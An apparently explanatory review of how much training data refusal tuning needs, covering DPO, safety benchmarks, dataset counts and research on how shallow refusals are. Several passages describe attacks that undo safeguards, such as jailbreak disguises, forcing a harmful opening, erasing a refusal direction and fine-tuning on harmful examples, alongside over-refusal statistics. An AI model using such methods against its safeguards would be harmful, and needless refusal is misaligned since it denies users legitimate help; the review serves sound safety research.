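# How much data safety and refusal tuning needs, and why adversarial preference data is hard to synthesise

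## Refusal tuning and the data it uses

Refusal tuning trains a language model on examples so that it declines harmful requests. It is one part of safety tuning, the wider effort to keep a model's output from doing damage, and developers usually do it after the model can already write fluent text. Each example is usually either a prompt with one good response, or a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. A common rule of thumb is that a developer needs 20,000 to 100,000 pairs, yet some experiments have changed a model's refusals with a few hundred examples. Comparing these figures requires some knowledge of how the training works and what each figure counts.

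### From predicting text to declining requests

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the internet. That objective doesn't address harm. Training the model to follow instructions doesn't solve this, since it will then follow harmful instructions too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) cites OpenAI's own report that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully and that OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

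The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes the desired response to each prompt, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. For a harmful prompt, the written response is a refusal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as standard practice in many training pipelines. In an influential early case, OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

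Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, while preference training also shows it bad ones. The basic unit of preference training is the preference pair, which is a prompt with a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer from scratch.

Ouyang and colleagues used their comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores two points above B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the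 labels. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from the supervised model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

InstructGPT is an imperfect precursor to refusal tuning because its training criteria put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful. The team put harmlessness first only in the final evaluations and left the conflict between the two to future work.

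### The DPO loss on one pair

The reinforcement-learning route needs several models and constant sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, whose best solution has a known form: the probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and a constant for that prompt. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the two probabilities. The constant then cancels, because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), given here for a single pair:

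$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one (w and l for "win" and "lose"). π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the supervised model from the step before. Each Δ is therefore the change in a response's log-probability from the reference. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the drift penalty. The loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

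Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The chosen response is a refusal, the rejected response answers the question, and β is 0.1. The log-probabilities below are invented. They are large negative numbers because each is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response.

| Stage | Refusal (chosen) | Answer (rejected) | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
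| Before training | −40 | −30 | 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −45 | 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 | 0.127 |
| Outcome B | −45 | −55 | 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2 | 0.127 |

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both Δ terms are 0 and the loss is log 2. The loss depends only on changes from the reference, so it does not reflect that this model starts out about 22,000 times more likely to give the answer than the refusal. In outcome A, the refusal has gained 5 and the answer has lost 15, which is what a developer wants.

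Outcome B has the same loss, but the refusal has become *less* likely and the answer's probability has fallen further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, possibly to other harmful answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that a DPO run meant only to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts in the generated datasets, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

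The loss also affects how much extra data helps. It weights each pair's effect on the model, and in this example the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 once the value inside σ reaches 2. A pair the model has already learned to order correctly has little further effect, so a large dataset full of easy pairs may help less than its size suggests.

### Four kinds of prompt

Safety data needs benign prompts as well as harmful ones, because a dataset with only harmful prompts contains nothing to discourage a model from refusing everything. Such a model would be, as Röttger and colleagues put it, perfectly harmless and completely useless. Each prompt is either harmful or benign, and makes its request either openly or in disguise. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a public training set that covers all four combinations.

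| Kind of prompt | Number in WildJailbreak | Mild example | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 50,050 | A request for a list of undercover agents working abroad | Refusal |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A request for a named woman's therapy records, dressed up as memory research with her consent | Refusal |
| Direct benign | 50,050 | How to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi | Answer |
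| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | A question about prejudice against left-handed people, wrapped in code words and odd instructions | Answer |

Papers often call a direct request "vanilla" and an adversarial one a "jailbreak". An adversarial request is a harmful request disguised or framed to stop the model from refusing it. The harmless prompts in the lower half are contrastive benign prompts, which resemble harmful ones, sometimes very closely, in wording, topic or form. For example, Röttger and colleagues contrast "kill a Python process", a routine programming task, with "kill a person".

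Language models wrote nearly all of WildJailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses to them, then language models rewrote the direct prompts to disguise them. Each adversarial harmful prompt is paired with the refusal written for its direct original, so the same refusal can appear in the dataset more than once, with prompts that look nothing alike.

### Two ways to fail

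A model can go wrong by answering what it should decline or by declining what it should answer, and each failure has its own rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour y, an attack method g and a target model f as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

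where x_1 to x_N are the test prompts that the attack method produces, f_T(x_i) is the model's response of T tokens, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the response carries out the behaviour and 0 if not.

This percentage depends heavily on T and c. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could change the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods, which searched the text for set phrases. The classifier matters just as much. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 100 responses for harm from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successful attacks, so a response that scored 4 counted as a successful defence.

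The other failure is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) follows a definition common among developers, under which a model over-refuses when it declines "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that the model declines, and here too the scorer must decide whether to count partial refusals. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by objecting to the idea of killing time at an airport and then suggesting ways to do it. Its over-refusal rate is 38%, or nearly 60% if partial refusals count.

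Three benchmarks recur in this literature. HarmBench measures how often attacks get a model to carry out 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. XSTest measures how often a model declines 250 handwritten safe questions that look unsafe, and includes 200 unsafe ones as a check. OR-Bench also measures over-refusal, using 80,000 machine-written safe prompts, about 1,000 of which form a hard subset. It adds 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

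A high refusal rate on the OR-Bench hard subset is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet needless refusals, because Cui and colleagues filled the subset with prompts that several of the largest or newest models had already declined. XSTest has the opposite problem because by 2024, according to the same team, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions.

A model's refusal rate on toxic prompts is almost meaningless without its refusal rate on safe ones, and vice versa. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two, so most of the models that looked safer were also refusing more safe prompts.

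### What a dataset's size counts

Papers report the size of their safety data in at least four units: prompts, prompt-response examples, preference pairs and human comparisons. The same dataset can have a very different size in each. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety dataset of the same name, built at Peking University, with 16,851 prompts. Each prompt has several responses, which makes 99,734 distinct prompt-response examples. Several people labelled each example, for a total of 333,963 safety labels, and annotators also made 361,903 comparisons between responses, or more than 21 per prompt. A paper could accurately report the dataset's size as about 17,000 prompts or about 360,000 comparisons.

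Rankings multiply the count even faster. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt. Ranking K responses settles K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yields between 6 and 36, and their 33,000 reward-model prompts would give between about 200,000 and nearly 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same prompt are not independent, so 36 of them are worth a good deal less than 36 from different prompts. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together instead.

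Papers also report different counts for the same dataset. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that its dataset of the same name, which is related to BeaverTails, has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-response examples and 166,800 preference entries. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) puts the preference entries at 83,400, exactly half, perhaps because it counts only one of two sets of judgements on the same responses. *DOG-DPO* (2026) describes more than 330,000 samples in 14 harm categories. *PKU-SafeRLHF* lists 19 categories, and both of the *DOG-DPO* figures match BeaverTails, so *DOG-DPO* either describes an older release or confuses the two datasets. *Suan* (2026) uses a version with "30K" in its name that contains about 27,000 samples.

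Even accurate counts of preference pairs and fine-tuning examples can't be converted into each other. WildJailbreak's 262,000 "pairs" are prompts with one response each, with no rejected responses to form preference pairs. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a comparison model trained by supervised fine-tuning, partly on the chosen responses from existing preference datasets. Its attack success rate on HarmBench's direct requests was 66.0%, higher than the 59.1% of a model with no refusal data, while training with WildJailbreak brought the rate down to 3.1%. The paper suggests the reason may be that a chosen response is often just the less bad of two poor ones, which seems plausible, though the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

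A reported dataset size may also exclude other training data. Wang and colleagues built their preference pairs from 10,000 safety prompts, but their models had already had supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 safety samples. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared sets of 14,000, 20,000 and 60,000 safety items, each mixed into about 260,000 general ones.

The fairest way to compare amounts of refusal data is to change only the number of examples and keep the unit of data, the model and the tests fixed. *WildTeaming at Scale* did this with prompt-response examples, scoring each model on both harmful and harmless prompts. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones made the model markedly safer, but raising the combined score above 95% took up to 60,000 safety examples.

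## What a few hundred examples can teach

Before WildJailbreak existed, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of refusal data can have a large effect. The team added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and responses from Alpaca, a public machine-written training set, and fine-tuned three pretrained models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) on each mixture. The safety examples began as questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote the responses, most of them refusals, and the team reviewed the results by hand.

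With no safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harm began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The other two models followed a similar pattern, and scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

"Substantial" is hard to convert into an attack success rate because the comparison used average harm scores, which a scoring model assigned on a scale from 0 to 4. That model also rated good answers to harmless questions as harmful, because its training data came only from conversations meant to provoke harm. The pattern in the results still held when the scoring model was retrained with helpful examples, and when OpenAI's moderation tool did the scoring. The test sets were small, ranging from 40 prompts on controversial topics to 178 on hate speech.

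Over-refusal grew along with safety. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. With only 50 prompts, that rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The wording of safety examples can affect how well they work. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), the model complied with harmful instructions more often. The difference in phrasing weakened the effect of the training even though it didn't disguise the request.

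### Refusals without the requests

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, used response tuning, which fine-tunes a pretrained model on responses without their prompts. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data into sets of 1,000 ordinary responses and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral on the mixtures.

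The resulting models refused harmful requests far more often than models trained without refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on full prompt-response examples, though they needed more refusals in their training data. Over-refusal on XSTest was about the same for both methods. The team also tried the idea without training, by placing four sample responses, one of them a refusal, in a pretrained model's prompt. This worked about as well as including the instructions with the responses.

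These models must have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining, since no fine-tuning example paired a harmful request with a refusal. However, each refusal gave the rule behind it, and an explanation of why the model won't help with a burglary also describes the request fairly well. The training text therefore still linked some kinds of harm to refusing.

### Why so little can be enough

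Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, and the opening largely determines what follows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested base models, which have had pretraining but no refusal training, by starting each response with a short refusal phrase and letting the model write the rest. With the most effective phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses on a 330-prompt benchmark fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Pretraining text contains many examples of people declining things, so a base model can already continue a refusal. Training can therefore produce most of the visible safety just by making the opening more likely.

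To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared chat models with their base versions, one token at a time, along the text of harmful answers:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here x is a harmful instruction, y is a harmful answer to it, and y_{<k} is the part of the answer before token k. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token, and it grows as those probabilities move further apart. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mostly changed how a response begins.

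The arithmetic of sequences allows this. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product close to 0 by lowering only the first factor, leaving the second close to 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, but it will probably finish a harmful answer if something gets it started. A change this shallow is also easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates.

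*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to how easy the rest of a refusal is to predict once it has begun. There is little to correct in the later tokens, so the training updates concentrate at the start. The depth also depends on the training method. Across three models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and most of the advantage persisted well past the opening.

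Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

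$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \mathrm{harmful}} x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \mathrm{harmless}} x(t)$$

x(t) is the list of activations for instruction t at one layer and one token position. The difference r is a direction in the space of possible activations. The team computed a candidate for every layer and for each token position just after the instruction, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the one that best controlled refusal. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One of them declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the team erased the component along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

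If refusal works like a single dial, a developer doesn't have to teach a separate rule for every kind of harm. Training only has to connect the model's existing ability to recognise harm to the dial, and a few hundred examples might well be enough. This is an inference, because all 13 models had already been through safety training. The experiment shows how refusal works once a model has learned it, but gives little evidence of how many examples it took to learn. Qi and colleagues' test on base models is more direct evidence.

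A single direction has also turned out to be too simple an account of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

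But when Joad and colleagues pushed a model along any of the 11 directions, it refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The dial therefore still describes what happens when someone intervenes, even though the underlying mechanism is more complicated. It may also help explain why Bianchi and colleagues' model became overcautious so quickly, since a small, one-sided dataset could increase refusal in general without teaching the model when not to refuse.

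Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They also showed that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. None of this shows that safety as a whole is a thin layer on top of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that researchers have located components for refusal only in particular models and attack settings.

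### Strengthening a model that already refuses

Bianchi et al. and An et al. started from pretrained models. Other small-data results come from finished chat models, where training only has to improve an existing behaviour.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models that had already had preference training. They combined 2,949 dangerous requests with known jailbreak styles to make 61,830 prompts. They then ran the training portion through each model and kept the prompts that it answered unsafely. The model's own unsafe answer became the rejected response, and a safe answer from a different model became the chosen one.

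This left between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, depending on the model, and training on them lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The paper's abstract attributes that drop to 2,000 samples, but the detailed results report it for the full set of pairs. Three of the four models made most of their gain in the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving steadily. The paper recommends that a safety dataset contain at least thousands of samples. However, Llama-3.1-70B began refusing many more safe prompts after about 2,000 pairs.

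At cloud prices, training alone would cost about $3 for the largest runs on the small models and $20 for those on the large ones. Across the whole project, safety testing took more than 1,000 hours of running time and DPO training about 45.

The improvement carried over to topics and attack styles that the team had kept out of training. The unseen topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. The unseen attacks were nine fixed templates, though one came from the same jailbreak method as two of the training templates. The scores depend on a judge model, Llama Guard 3, which agreed with human reviewers about 78% of the time after the team excluded cases the reviewers found uncertain. Differences of a few points between models may therefore mean little.

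Li, An and colleagues (2026) used the smallest training set, 100 harmful prompts, in *SafeSteer*. They first used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a model's refusal direction, which took another 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts. Adding that direction to a copy of the model produced a teacher that refuses everything. They then identified the 50 tokens that the direction boosted most consistently. The model wrote its own responses, eight for each of the 100 prompts, so no one had to write refusals. Training moved the model's probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

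The table gives the average attack success rate over seven sets of test prompts. For comparison, the last column has the results of DPO on the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with an even mix of safety and helpfulness preferences.

| Model | Before | SafeSteer | DPO on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 8.89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 4.42% |
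| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 15.76% |

SafeSteer beat a far larger dataset on all four models, and on two of them the larger dataset worsened the results. But these models already refused about 95% or more of the test prompts, and Llama-3-8B improved by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a model that can already refuse, and they tested no models above 10 billion parameters. Their result is not evidence that 100 prompts could teach a base model to refuse, because a base model might have no usable refusal direction.

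Qi and colleagues also strengthened an existing chat model by training it on 256 examples that start partway into a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier responses, to preserve its other behaviour. Before this training, attacks that forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 42.1% of the time. Afterwards they succeeded 2.8% of the time, and the model lost only a little general helpfulness. The improvement is impressive for 256 examples, but they targeted one known weakness.

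### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use a fixed list of prompts, but a real attacker can see what the model refuses and keep changing the request until something works. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and wrote that they expected expert attackers to find ways around their models. An and colleagues used standard benchmarks of harmful requests, and SafeSteer's seven test sets were also fixed. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did test jailbreaks, but they didn't adapt their templates to the newly trained models.

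Qi and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test with an automated search for text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. On one benchmark, the 256 recovery examples cut the attack's success rate from 65.6% to 19.0%. That is still several times the 2.8% rate for forced openings, the failure that the examples directly addressed. Searches of this kind also usually aim for an agreeable opening, the weakness that the new training was meant to fix. An attacker who knew about the fix could target a different weakness. The recovery examples covered at most the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that an attack can also succeed later in a response.

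Sometimes an attacker can succeed just by trying repeatedly. In the same study, Llama 2's chat model gave no harmful responses to the 330 benchmark prompts under ordinary conditions. When the team sampled responses under many different settings for how randomly the model picks its words, the attack success rate was 54.9%. The recovery examples reduced it to 11.3%.

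## Where the figure of 20,000 to 100,000 comes from

The range of 20,000 to 100,000 pairs seems to summarise the sizes of the safety datasets that developers have built, along with the results of a few experiments that varied the amount of safety data. The experiments deserve more weight, because a dataset's size shows how much a team decided to collect, which may be far more or far less than its model needed. The range does not follow from any theory. A theory would have to predict a model's attack success rate from the number and kind of examples in its training, and no one appears to have published one for refusals.

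### The sizes of published datasets

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's description of how it trained its R1 reasoning model, reports a figure just above the range. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The training was pointwise, so the reward model learned to judge one response at a time instead of choosing between two, as it would with preference pairs.

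DeepSeek did use pairs for a separate helpfulness reward model. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the two responses in each pair four times, in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs whose average score difference was more than 1. Someone looking for a typical number of safety pairs could easily use either figure by mistake.

The table compares the size of DeepSeek's safety data with other published sizes. A dash means the unit doesn't apply or there is no clear count.

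| Safety data | Prompts | Prompt-response examples | Comparisons or preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues (2023) | – | 100 to 2,000 | – |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 16,851 | 99,734 | 361,903 |
| Meta's scaling test for Llama 2 (2023) | – | up to about 100,000 | – |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 44,600 | 265,000 | 83,400 or 166,800 |
| WildJailbreak (2024) | 261,534 | 261,534 | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, safety reward model | 106,000 | – | – |
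| Tan and colleagues (2025) | – | – | 14,000 to 60,000 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | – | 50,000 | pairs built from 10,000 prompts |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2025) | – | – | 2,153 to 6,410 |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 100 | 800 | – |

Most of the larger datasets fall in or near the range in at least one column. BeaverTails, for example, is below the range in prompts, at its upper edge in examples and at more than three times its upper limit in comparisons. The last column is the only one that matches the wording of the rule, and its values run from about 2,000 to more than 360,000.

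A large public dataset also doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested existing preference datasets one at a time. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison data, lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench's direct requests from 59.1% to 45.3%, while fine-tuning on those from Safe-RLHF raised it to 77.4%. Developers who choose a size because earlier datasets had it may be copying a size that never worked especially well.

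### Llama 2 with up to 100,000 safety samples

Meta directly tested the effect of the amount of safety data in 2023, while developing the chat versions of Llama 2. It kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and trained six versions of the model, using 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. One reward model then scored the responses for safety, and another scored them for helpfulness.

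The average safety score rose substantially as the safety data increased, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta suggested that this was because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

One of Meta's published examples shows how the response to a single prompt changed. The user asks for "hilariously spicy roasts" for a comedy roast, where people insult each other for fun.

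| Safety samples | Share of all training data | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Crude jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | A crude joke and a warning not to hurt anyone | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25,000 | 2.7% | A refusal, then an offer of milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50,000 | 5.3% | A refusal | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 10% | A refusal | 0.93 | 0.38 |

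The big change comes between 10,000 and 25,000 samples, close to the bottom of the popular range. But this is only one prompt, and a fairly harmless one. The safety reward model scored the jokes very low and the refusals very high. The average score can therefore rise because the model refuses more, even if the refusals prevent no harm.

Meta measured false refusals separately. They were extremely rare on ordinary prompts, rising from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one prompt to eight. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for something harmless, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and the model replied that Christmas crack was a dangerous and illegal drug. When another prompt asked the model to play someone with strong opinions about pizza, it stayed in character with 50,000 safety samples but declined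 with 100,000, the top of the range.

The 100,000 samples were probably prompts with one response each, because Meta trained each version from the pretrained model with its supervised fine-tuning recipe. This isn't entirely clear, though, because Meta placed the experiment in its reinforcement-learning stage. Human annotators can't have written most of the samples as safe demonstrations, because Meta stopped collecting those after a few thousand and switched to collecting comparisons between responses.

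The amount of safety data a model needs may also depend on its pretraining. Meta deliberately left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data, where a classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as likely to be toxic. Meta reported that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer safety examples to become reasonably safe. That would make sense if refusal tuning relies mostly on a model's existing ability to recognise harm, since a model that has rarely seen harmful text is likely to be worse at recognising it.

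### WildJailbreak with 2,000 to 60,000 examples

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives a more informative curve because it reports how often attacks succeeded. The team mixed different amounts of WildJailbreak with 150,000 general examples and fine-tuned the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each mixture. Each set of safety examples had about as many direct prompts as disguised ones, and about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

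The next table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts. "New disguises" are test prompts that the team made the same way as the training data. "Public templates" are jailbreaks that combine HarmBench requests with human-written templates known as Do Anything Now. The last column gives the refusal rate on disguised harmless prompts.

| Safety examples | Share of all training data | Direct requests | New disguises | Public templates | Harmless prompts refused |
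|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 11.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 21.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 28.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

For direct requests, the first 2,000 examples produced nearly all the improvement. The model still answered 11 of the 159 requests, and another 58,000 examples reduced that to four. This agrees with the results from smaller datasets, especially since only about half of the 2,000 examples were refusals.

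The largest amount the team tried in this mixture was 60,000 examples, so the paper's statement that it took up to 60,000 to pass 95% does not mean that 60,000 are needed. The 95% is an average over harmful and harmless prompts. On the new disguises and their harmless counterparts, that average had already reached 95.2% with 10,000 examples.

The results on public templates are stronger evidence for using a large dataset. About a third of those attacks still worked after training on 2,000 examples, and almost a quarter worked after 20,000. The rate fell to 12.3% at 40,000 and did not improve with more data. Because these templates came from outside the team's own process for writing disguises, they are a better test of how the training would hold up against unfamiliar attacks.

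The curve is also noisy. With 4,000 examples, the model did slightly worse than with 2,000 on both direct requests and new disguises, so a difference of a point or two between neighbouring rows means little.

The team ran a second series with 300,000 general examples and between 20,000 and 200,000 safety examples. Ten times as much safety data lowered the attack success rate on direct requests from 6.9% to 3.1% and raised the average score on the disguised prompts from 95.7% to 98.4%. Those gains took a lot of extra data, but they may be worth having in a product with millions of users, where a small failure rate still means many harmful answers. Scores for general ability didn't fall consistently in either series.

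### Different harms and different amounts

Total counts hide the fact that some kinds of harm respond to extra data for much longer than others. Tan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, divided harmful prompts into three groups:

- Explicit prompts contain a dangerous or forbidden subject but no ill intent. A user might ask about trying a sedative because it has good reviews online.
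- Implicit prompts express ill intent without any obviously dangerous term, as in an insult aimed at people from a particular region.
- Mixed prompts contain both.

The team trained Qwen2-7B's chat model on increasing amounts of safety data, together with about 260,000 general examples, and used GPT-4 to judge whether its responses were safe. The share of safe responses to implicit prompts rose quickly and then levelled off, but for explicit prompts it kept rising.

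Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge. A model can learn a general way of responding to malice, but it can't refuse to recommend a drug if it hasn't learned what the drug is. Each new substance or slur may need its own example.

To see how the groups interact, the team held the number of implicit examples at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 while increasing the explicit examples from 0 to 100,000. Both scores improved at first, but after that, adding more explicit examples helped only with explicit prompts. Going beyond 3,000 implicit examples made little difference. The team concluded that an ordinary mixture would need at least 60,000 safety examples for the best results, but that far fewer could be enough if the mixture was carefully composed. They chose a set of 14,000 examples, with 10,000 explicit, 3,000 implicit and 1,000 mixed.

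They compared this set with 20,000 and 60,000 examples under ordinary DPO. The results below are for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The three safety columns give the share of safe responses, and the last column averages scores on tests of general ability.

| Safety data | Share of all training data | Bal-Safe | BeaverTails test | WildChat sample | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 0.538 | 0.954 | 0.806 | 0.673 |
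| 20,000, ordinary DPO | 7.1% | 0.709 | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.673 |
| 60,000, ordinary DPO | 18.8% | 0.776 | 0.993 | 0.952 | 0.598 |
| 14,000 composed, modified DPO | 5.1% | 0.902 | 0.982 | 0.935 | 0.679 |

Training on the smallest set gave by far the best result on Bal-Safe, without the large drop in general ability that came with 60,000 examples. But the 60,000 examples gave slightly better results on the two public tests.

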